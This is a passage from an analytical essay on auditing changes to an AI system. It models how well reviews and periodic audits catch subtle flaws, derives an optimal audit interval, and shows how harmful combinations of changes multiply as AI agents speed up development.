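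The calculation also assumes that the audit finds flaws that escaped review as easily as any others. Suppose three quarters of harmful changes are obvious and the rest are subtle. Review catches all the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 80% overall. The audit would catch 60% of obvious flaws and 20% of subtle ones, or half overall. But only subtle flaws reach the audit, so it finds just a fifth of them and leaves 0.32. If the audit can find only flaws that review also finds, it adds nothing, which is roughly what happened with the GPT-4o update. Making the full audit different from the review may therefore help more than making it longer.

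If audits become cheap, the team can run them more often. Let $C$ be the cost of one audit, $D$ the damage that a live flaw does in a year, and $f$ the number of flaws a year that escape review but that an audit can find, here 0.2. With an audit every $T$ years, each of these flaws is live for $T/2$ years on average, so the yearly cost of audits and damage is

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{f D T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest when} \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{fD}}.$$

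The winning team in DARPA's contest spent about \$2,000 per project on scanning. If a live flaw did \$1 million of damage a year, the best interval between audits at that price would be about seven weeks. The best interval varies with the square root of the price, so the price has to fall to a quarter for the interval to halve. More frequent audits find flaws sooner, but they leave fewer behind only if each audit has a new chance of finding what the last one missed. The 0.09 in the table depends on that new chance, so repeating an identical test would not achieve it.

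The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily and that the team can stop it. But the team can't undo some steps, such as publishing a model's weights, so it should run a full audit before taking one, no matter how recent the last audit was.

Harm that arises only in combination changes the result most. The 200 changes form 19,900 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 is harmful, there are about two harmful pairs a year. A reviewer who tests each change separately against the old version finds neither, so the yearly audit has to find both and on average misses one. (A reviewer who tests each change on the current version has some chance of noticing the problem when the second change arrives.)

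The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of changes. If AI agents let the team make 400 changes a year, individually harmful changes double to four, while harmful pairs quadruple to about eight. The team will then reach 200 changes in six months instead of a year, so the audit of the whole system is due six months earlier.
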